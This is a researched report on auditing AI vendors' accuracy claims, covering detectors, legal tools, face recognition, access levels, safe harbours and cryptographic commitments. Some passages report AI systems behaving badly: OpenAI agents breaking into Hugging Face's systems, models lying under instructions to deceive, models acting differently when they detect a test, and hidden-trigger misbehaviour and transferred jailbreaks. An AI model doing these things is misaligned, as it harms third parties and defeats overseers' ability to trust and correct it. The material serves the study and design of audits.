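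Pangram's claim of a low error rate has held up well. Earlier audits, some by the company itself, had put its false positive rate below 0.1%. Only the test on web pages was large enough to confirm a rate that low, but it covered Pangram 4, and the earlier tests used older versions. Half of Jabarian and Imas's passages came from old novels and none were student essays, so a university should still test a detector on its own students' work.

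Originality.ai did much worse in Epoch AI's test than in the earlier one. Sixteen of its 19 false positives were on fiction. The software version, passages and settings all differed between the two tests, so the results don't show which of these caused the decline.

Detectors miss more AI text when people try to evade them. Epoch AI gave three language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the resulting pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. With a plain prompt that didn't ask for imitation, the three detectors together missed AI text in only three of 891 checks. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text from StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to sound human. GPTZero missed around half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught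 nearly all the longer ones.

#### Writers in a second language

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. In the three admissions rounds before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged almost no essays, and it did no worse on international applicants or on those who had taken an English test. Earlier research, by contrast, had found detectors biased against people who write in English as a second language.

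In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The older essays suggest that international applicants used AI more. Without those essays, a university might suspect that GPTZero was biased against international applicants.

This is good evidence for a narrow claim, because the researchers counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence, and applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many students. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, although they report similar main results with Pangram. Sensitivity is a separate problem for non-English text. Pangram 4 detected 71% of the AI-written texts in the non-English benchmark used in *The uneven rise*.

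#### Text that people edited with AI

Detectors also have to deal with text that a person wrote and an AI model edited. In one section of its programme, NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. It rejected 178 submissions based partly or wholly on Pangram's scores, and requested evidence of compliance for another 123.

The organisers first ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. They also had a language model edit ten short passages from such papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the rules allowed, but with only ten passages, the true error rate for any one type of edit could be as high as 26%.

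The score depended heavily on how Pangram divided each paper. Pangram normally classifies blocks of 250 to 350 words and reports the share of blocks that look AI-written. With blocks of that size, 43% of submissions scored 90% or more, compared with 13% when the blocks were about 100 words. The organisers chose the smaller blocks to avoid overstating AI use, although this meant missing more of it. With the smaller blocks, three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written from scratch scored below 90%.

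### Legal research tools

In 2023, three companies that sold AI research tools to lawyers made promises about hallucinations that, taken literally, state an error rate of zero. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, carried out at Stanford on just over 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly five to seven percentage points either way, so chance can't explain why the tools' rates were above zero.

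LexisNexis had made its promise about citations, but the study scored whole answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. A tool could therefore link only to real cases and still be counted as hallucinating if it misdescribed one. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement is unlikely to realize that the promise covers only the citations.

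Thomson Reuters objected to the choice of product. The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which answers questions from the company's practice guides. Critics pointed out that lawyers researching case law would use a different product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The Stanford team had asked for access to that product, but the company had refused. It then granted access, and in the revised study the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the legal tools, 33%.

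Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the sort of questions its customers ask, and that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely ask. Some of the Stanford questions deliberately included false premises to test whether the tool would accept them. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how often an average customer gets a wrong answer, but the promise to avoid hallucinations made no exception for unusual questions. The company could have settled the matter by publishing its questions and marking scheme.

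These results are more than two years old, and vendors have since changed the models behind their products. The largest vendors are often missing from newer comparisons. LexisNexis joined a comparison of legal AI tools by the testing company Vals AI but withdrew before Vals published it in February 2025. Vals's comparison of legal research tools that October included neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. A vendor that can withdraw after seeing its results is more likely to stay if they are good, though a withdrawal doesn't prove that a product did badly.

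### NIST's face recognition tests

Most of these studies were single projects, but NIST tests face recognition continuously. Vendors submit software, NIST runs it free of charge on photographs the vendors don't have, and anyone can read the results. A 2018 NIST report covered more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. By 2026 vendors had submitted more than 350 algorithms to one part of the programme, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

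In one-to-one matching, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. NIST sets the same false match rate for every algorithm, for example one in a million pairs of different people, and measures how often each fails to match two photographs of the same person. This prevents vendors from improving their ranking by choosing a convenient threshold. An algorithm from Iris ID failed on 1.1% of same-person pairs of border photographs and ranked 112th.

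The other main part covers one-to-many searches, in which software looks for a face in a database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports these error rates for a stated threshold and database size, because both matter. If software wrongly matches one in a million pairs, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search of $N$ people is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^N$$

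If a face recognition algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% when searching a database of 10,000 people and 63% when searching a database of a million. Real algorithms don't behave exactly like this, but a police force still can't apply a one-to-one figure to a search of its mugshots.

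NIST also separates "identification", where the software returns only faces that score above a threshold, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero. In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces even if the person isn't in the database, in which case a human examiner has to reject them all. The software's accuracy at ranking faces doesn't measure how well examiners do this.

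The programme tests algorithms, so its results leave out much of what determines how a deployed system performs. A buyer's cameras may be worse, and its staff may set a different threshold. The vendor also chooses which algorithm to submit, which may not be the version it sells. The programme did not report on demographic differences until December 2019, when NIST published a report covering nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

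Vendors advertise their NIST results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "Top Results in NIST's Latest Face Recognition Benchmark", a headline with no error rate or threshold. Rankings also vary with the photographs. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one algorithm ranked anywhere from 131st to 181st across photograph types. NIST warns that naming a product in a report is not an endorsement.

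### Why claimed and measured figures differ

A sepsis model looks better if the test includes many people who plainly aren't ill. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were presumably easy to tell from septic ones. The mix of patients also affected version 1, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

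**Definition of success.** Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the research definition that the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A vendor could honestly advertise any of the three AUCs.

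In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4 at a threshold of 0.5. When the researchers used the best threshold for each type of text, it missed at most 4.4% of that model's passages of any type. The best threshold for novels was 0.003. The researchers found these thresholds using the test passages themselves, whose authorship they knew. A buyer who doesn't know who wrote the texts can't do this, so the figure at a threshold fixed in advance is the safer guide.

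Wong's team counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated was counted as not septic, and any alarm the model raised for them counted as false. The labels could also make the model look more accurate than it was, because its alerts were live during the study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made it count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta's team avoided the problem by keeping the scores hidden.

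**Age of the test.** Epic dismissed one critical study of its sepsis model because the company had since released an updated version, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Version 2 did turn out to be better, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the old results still applied to them. Tests of AI-text detectors can go out of date faster, because makers can update the detectors without notice and new language models write differently. Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to change and call for routine public audits.

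These cases can't show how often vendors' figures are wrong. Researchers are more likely to examine a product that is widely used or already under suspicion, and a study that contradicts a vendor is more newsworthy than one that confirms its figures, so published cases probably over-represent failures. Comparisons that let vendors withdraw under-represent them. To estimate the rate fairly, someone would have to pick stated figures at random from products on sale, test each under the conditions the vendor named, and publish every result.

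## Getting access, and the objections vendors raise

A tester who picks products at random first has to get access to them. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because their hospital already used it. The Stanford team that tested legal research tools got access to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw product only after publishing results for a different one. To check a plain accuracy figure, a tester usually needs only good test cases and permission to run them. Checking some other claims requires looking inside the model or the company.

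### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model from access to information about it. Black-box access lets an auditor give the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gave each word. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the activations (the values it computes for a particular input), and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

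For the invented essay detector, each level would let a tester check a different kind of claim:

| Access | What the tester gets | A claim the tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | A few tries on the vendor's website | "It never makes a mistake" (one error disproves this) |
| Black-box queries | Thousands of tries at a known version and threshold | "It wrongly flags at most 1% of student essays" |
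| Scores or probabilities | The number behind each decision | "Raising the threshold to 0.9 would halve the false alarms" |
| White-box | Weights and activations | "It takes no account of the writer's first language" |
| Documents and logs | Training data, test records, records of use | "We didn't train it on the test essays" |

A tester who can see the scores can calculate both error rates at every threshold from a single run. A tester who sees only a flag or a pass for each essay can calculate them for just one threshold per run, and can test other thresholds only if the vendor allows the tester to change the setting.

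Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. Queries give direct evidence of how the audited system behaves in practice. They also work for any kind of model, because the auditor doesn't need to know how it computes its answers. If a vendor offered documents but no queries, the auditor would have to trust the vendor's error rate.

### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so a test set can miss rare failures, such as misbehavior triggered by a hidden phrase. Auditors also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

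White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, because they can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a mistake, while black-box testers have to guess. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors who can retrain a model can also look for dangerous abilities that its developer has suppressed, since training on a few new examples can restore them.

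A model's activations can help auditors check claims that something never happens. Suppose a vendor says its chatbot doesn't tailor answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can compare answers given to conservative and liberal users, but might miss the topics where the answers differ. If an auditor with white-box access couldn't tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence for the vendor's claim.

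Most of these arguments concern a model's worst behaviour or the reasons for its answers. An accuracy figure is an average over a named population, and an auditor can estimate it from a random sample without knowing how the model works. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Random sampling from the named population supplies the assumption needed to check a stated figure, but it can't show that no input will ever make a chatbot reveal a customer's data.

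In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, Google took the opposite position from Casper and colleagues. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google was right about error rates, because nobody can determine a false positive rate by reading source code. But "always" is too strong, since an auditor may need the code or the training data to find out why a system fails.

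### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can make up for another. They simulated three audits, using a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, the number of queries and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

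| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
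| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then barely at all |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal layers and by 0.06 with them |
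| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest sizes | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The error in the fairness column is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap, so 0.10 means the estimate is off by ten percentage points on average. The AUC here measures how well the probe separates dishonest answers from honest ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

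The researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial data, and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment to produce a wide range of fairness gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. Access to the classifiers' internals helped little because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a classifier's outputs, and the probe already had those outputs.

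An auditor who can send enough queries doesn't need a probe. Estimating the difference between a classifier's positive rates for two groups to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 4,800 queries per group. The experiment stopped at 100 queries, so it probably understates what plain black-box testing can do.

**Manipulated answers.** Here the simulated developer cheated by running a different input through the classifier and reporting the result. The researchers chose a substitute that reversed the answer but left the classifier about equally confident. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the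 input added 0.05, plausibly because it retained traces of the input that later layers had lost.

Even with every layer, the average AUC is about 0.69, so many mistakes remain. The cheating developer handed over real internal values from the substitute input, but a more determined one could try to forge those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect several consistent layers to be harder to fake than one answer.

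The third audit, on lies, used existing language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each had judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had those instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

With 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90. With one internal layer, it reached 0.92 on 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. On average, more data could therefore nearly make up for missing access, but not fully. Full access raised the AUC by 0.08 for Google's model, from 0.91 with the text alone, and by 0.21 for Mistral's, from 0.78. A rule that set the level of access by testing one model could therefore easily be wrong for another.

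The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user says they intend harm. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the three models tested. More training data usually made these results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive, which these other lies don't involve.

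### How far the results carry over

Small classifiers are useful in this kind of experiment because the researchers know the right answers. They measured each classifier's true gap on 10,000 separate cases and chose which answers to falsify, which nobody could do with a commercial product. The results show where evidence for each kind of claim is likely to be. A bare yes or no doesn't show which input produced it, and that should also be true of a large classifier.

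The numbers themselves won't carry over to real products. Each classifier had five inputs and three internal layers and was trained on artificial data. The probe for fairness gaps was trained on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, while an auditor of a hiring tool may have only that tool. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, so the experiment didn't measure the cost of running a commercial model thousands of times. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better method might achieve more than their probes with the same resources.

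Their charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test cases, so the results look somewhat better than an auditor with one attempt should expect. The third audit did use large language models, but the conversations came from a benchmark and the lies were mostly of one kind.

The experiment suggests that regulators should specify data and computing power as well as access. A vendor that refuses to reveal its weights could offer more queries instead. That may be a good trade for an auditor measuring an error rate or a fairness gap, but it would be a bad one for an auditor who suspects the vendor of falsifying answers.

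### Trade secrets

Companies have a good reason to keep some information from rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic to see how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then had parts of METR's report removed. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) explains that the removed parts were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. If the technology is dangerous, helping rivals speed up could harm the public as well as Anthropic's sales.

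White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepts that the cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, December 4. He recognises the case for not publishing the material but says it doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for the full report by December 11.

Byrne's distinction between publishing and disclosing answers much of the objection. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts with penalties for leaks, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI auditors, who could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, may let a vendor prove some facts about a model without showing it to anyone.

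The objection is weakest when the test only checks a stated figure. Customers already see the essay detector's answers, so a tester who sends it 3,000 essays learns nothing about its design that a large university couldn't. A vendor that refused the test would be protecting its advertised error rate from being checked.

#### Who controls the report

Secrecy also affects what auditors can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees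 watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI disputed part of this account, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it removed secret details but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that it let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

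A company's right to remove secrets from an audit report is hard to limit, because readers may need information the company considers secret to judge the risk. The contract can be much simpler for an audit of a stated accuracy figure. Before the test, the two sides can agree that the auditor will publish the error rates, sample size and method whatever the result, and that the vendor can remove only items on a written list.

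#### A restricted inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation as a case of limited authority. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, including one added by OpenAI. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general account of the scope and terms.

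The investigators took a more favourable view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data each time. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

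The terms still prevented the investigators from examining how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about drafting and cuts, though they stood by their conclusions. A vendor with the same control over a test of its product's accuracy could steer the auditor towards the tasks the product does best.

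### Privacy, misuse and copying

Vendors may object that an audit puts users' privacy at risk. A realistic test may require medical records, contracts or students' essays, and chatbot logs can be even more sensitive. Even black-box queries carry some risk, because researchers have used them to extract training data from language models.

Testers can avoid most of this by bringing their own cases. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model used records they already held, and the essay detector's tester can ask students for permission or use essays that are already public. If the claim concerns the vendor's own data, the data can stay on the vendor's computers under a method that Casper and colleagues describe. The auditor writes a test using a mock model and mock data, then submits it to the vendor to run on the real ones. This protects privacy but does less to prevent cheating, because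 the auditor has to trust the vendor to run the test as written.

**Security and misuse.** Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. The danger is greatest with the weights of a powerful model. If they leak, the developer can't take them back, and anyone who gets a copy can train away the model's safeguards.

Auditors can study a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues propose software that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. They add that rival companies regularly recruit a developer's employees, who may therefore pose a greater risk than auditors. But they acknowledge that designing the software is an unsolved problem, because some results would let a clever auditor reconstruct parts of the model. They are also unsure whether companies could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly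 as they hold their staff. These risks are a good reason to restrict white-box access to a very capable model to a few vetted people, but they don't justify refusing ordinary queries about a permit-checking tool.

**Copying through queries.** A rival could pose as an auditor, collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation. With simple models, copying can be very easy. Suppose a lender's model multiplies 20 facts about an applicant by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of default:

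$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

The formula has 21 unknown numbers, so anyone who gets exact probabilities for 21 well-chosen applicants can solve for all of them. The lender would have good reason to give auditors only a yes or no, or a rounded probability. Auditors could still use those answers to measure the error rate at the lender's threshold, though someone trying to copy the formula could build a rough imitation from many of them.

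Large models have too many parameters for this, and imitating one usually takes many answers. A vendor that sells access to the public already risks imitation by every customer. It can cap an auditor's queries at the number the test requires and forbid the auditor to train a model on the answers. The objection is stronger for a vendor that sells only to a few known customers, but such a vendor could let the auditor run the test on one of those customers' systems.

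### Cost, delay and lawsuits

Audits take money and staff time. The investigators in the OpenAI inquiry used about $400,000 in free computing credits in six days and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Few small vendors could support a similar inquiry, and a vendor with many customers might face repeated requests.

Most tests of a stated figure are much smaller. The strictest test of the essay detector described earlier needs about 2,550 student essays, and running them costs the vendor very little. Most of the work is collecting and labelling cases, which the tester can do without the vendor. A vendor can also reduce the number of requests by accepting one thorough test whose results every buyer can use. On-site access to a model's internals costs far more, so it makes sense only for claims that queries can't settle.

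Delay is a more serious problem if a vendor must wait for an audit before each release, since it may update its software every few weeks. Holding back a version that fixes a dangerous error could do more harm than releasing it untested. One compromise is to let the vendor release the update but require it to say plainly, until a tester has run the new version, that the published figure is for the previous one. This wouldn't be good enough for software that can injure people or lead a government to cancel visas.

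Vendors also fear giving evidence to people who may sue them. BSA, a software trade group, warned the American government that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine their products less thoroughly and find fewer problems. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that outside pressure may discourage honest self-examination, but still considers internal checks unlikely to be enough. A law could require a vendor to publish outside test results but let it keep its engineers' frank memos private, because the tester doesn't need the memos to measure an error rate.

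Auditors also face lawsuits if they approve a product that later fails. One organisation told NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, the questions they answer should be as close to yes-or-no as possible. "Is the false positive rate at most 1%?" fits this better than "Is the detector fair?" Auditors would still need to be free to say the sample was too small to tell.

### Contracts that forbid testing

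Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Database companies adopted these terms, still called DeWitt clauses, in the 1980s after a University of Wisconsin team that included David DeWitt published tests in which Oracle's product did badly. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using one because its wording could mislead customers about their legal rights, but the decision didn't outlaw all such clauses. A city buying a permit-checking tool should therefore strike out any ban on testing or publication before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

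AI companies' terms of service can obstruct testers in another way. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that the leading companies' terms prohibited attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which is also how researchers test those safeguards. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't break such a rule. But to test a vendor's claim that its chatbot complies with at most 1% of requests for illegal instructions, a tester would have to send at least 299 of those requests, and the vendor's software might well wrongly flag the tester as a criminal.

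Companies can close a researcher's account for breaking the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Their co-author Reid Southen had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation, which cost him hundreds of dollars in fees. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects on the same model.

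The paper doesn't show how common this is. Its evidence comes largely from the co-authors' experience and conversations with colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect the researchers involved. They note that their sample leaves out people who never started because of the terms. Companies may also have changed their policies since early 2024.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. One, a legal safe harbour, would commit them not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. In the United States a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed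 period, usually 90 days.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Companies could instead offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend.

Several companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over who counted as acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though its scope remained somewhat unclear.

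One worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards, possibly in court. Someone who used a chatbot's illegal instructions or immediately published them would get no protection. A company's promise can't shield anyone from criminal prosecution, so researchers who test whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures would need the government to protect them. Companies that choose which universities do the vetting can also leave out their critics.

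A narrower promise would cover most stated figures. A vendor that advertises an error rate could promise to let anyone with a lawful copy or account test it and publish the result, provided they disclose their method and don't use the system's answers to build a competing product. The vendor would not have to hand over weights, documents or logs. If it still refused, it would have to explain why customers should believe a figure they aren't allowed to check.

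## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

A vendor can let outsiders test its product and still make the result meaningless. Suppose an auditor finds that the essay detector wrongly flags 1% of student essays. Universities can rely on that figure only if they use the same detector the auditor tested and the vendor didn't tailor it to the test.

A vendor that knows the test essays can tune the detector to them. The error rate measured on those essays may then be badly wrong for all others.

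A vendor can also recognise the auditor's account and give it a better model, or correct individual answers before sending them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the precedent of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that behaved differently in emissions tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, from a 2025 Reuters investigation. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner, and Meta avoided the cost of vetting every advertiser. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, even if the vendor did not intend it.

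Finally, the vendor can change the model after the audit. It might release an update, or save money by storing the model's weights less precisely (quantization). The new version may be more or less accurate, but the published figure describes the old one.

### Tying a score to one model

Cryptography can tie a test result to one model while the vendor keeps its weights secret. It takes two tools.

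A cryptographic commitment is a published string of characters that ties a vendor to one model without revealing it. In a simple version, the vendor makes this string by running the model's file and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a different string. Nobody can feasibly find a second model that produces the same string, or work out the weights from it.

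A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a vendor could prove that the model behind a given code flags 8 of a given set of 1,000 essays, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the model. The vendor has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement.

For the essay detector, the check would work like this:

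1. The vendor publishes a commitment to version 3.2, including its threshold.
2. The auditor draws the test essays at random and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the detector on them and returns the answers, with a proof that the committed version produced them.
4. The auditor checks the proof, compares the answers with the right ones, and signs the commitment together with the error rates.
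5. When a university later submits an essay, the vendor returns the answer with a proof that it came from the same committed version.

The proof in step 3 prevents the vendor from using a special model for the auditor, and the proofs in step 5 expose any later change. Without step 5, the vendor could keep producing proofs from the audited model while customers used another, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". To update the detector, the vendor publishes a new commitment and has the new version tested.

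The commitment has to cover everything that affects the answers. A seller of a legal research tool who commits only to the language model can still change the instructions, filters or case database around it. The proof covers only the calculation, so it can't show that the auditor labelled the essays correctly or that those essays resemble a particular university's.

### When the vendor sees the test data first

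An accuracy certificate can be misleading if the vendor is able to see the test data before committing to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that allow this and shows that a dishonest vendor could obtain a certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh cases from the same population.

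The vendor had committed to one model, and the cryptographic proof correctly showed that model's score on the audit data. But the assumption that this score would carry over to new cases was wrong. A model's score on a random sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the population only if the model is independent of the sample, and a vendor that already has the sample can tailor the model to it.

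The researchers deliberately made their models as inaccurate as possible outside the audit, so the gap shows what a vendor could do, not what vendors usually do. Their main experiments used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But a vendor could gain an advantage without knowing the whole test set, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't detect the cheating.

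Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Three don't protect against it, and the other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as their designers suggest.

The remedy is for the vendor to commit first and the auditor to draw the test data afterwards. Suppose the vendor claims an error rate of at most $t$, and the auditor passes the model if its error rate on $n$ fresh cases is at most $t + \delta$. The chance of failing a model that meets the claim, and the chance of passing one whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$, are each at most

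$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and a $\delta$ of two percentage points, both chances are below 0.1%. A vendor that claimed at most 5% errors would pass with up to 7% in the sample, and the certificate would support "at most 9%". With 40,000 cases and a $\delta$ of one point, the certificate would support "at most 7%". Because this formula works for any error rate, it requires more cases than necessary when the rate is low. An exact binomial calculation would support the same "at most 9%" with fewer than 2,000 cases, which helps when the vendor has to prove every answer.

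The auditor needs new data for each audit because the vendor saw the test cases during the previous one. Luck and colleagues suggest instead using cryptographic methods to hide the test data from the vendor, even during the audit, or running continuous checks on customers' own queries. Both approaches have drawbacks that they leave for later work.

Even without proofs, an auditor can wait to draw the test cases until the vendor has frozen a version and published its hash. The auditor still has to trust that the vendor ran the frozen version in the test. But if a dispute arises, a court-appointed expert could check the stored file against the hash and rerun the test.

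### What the proofs cost

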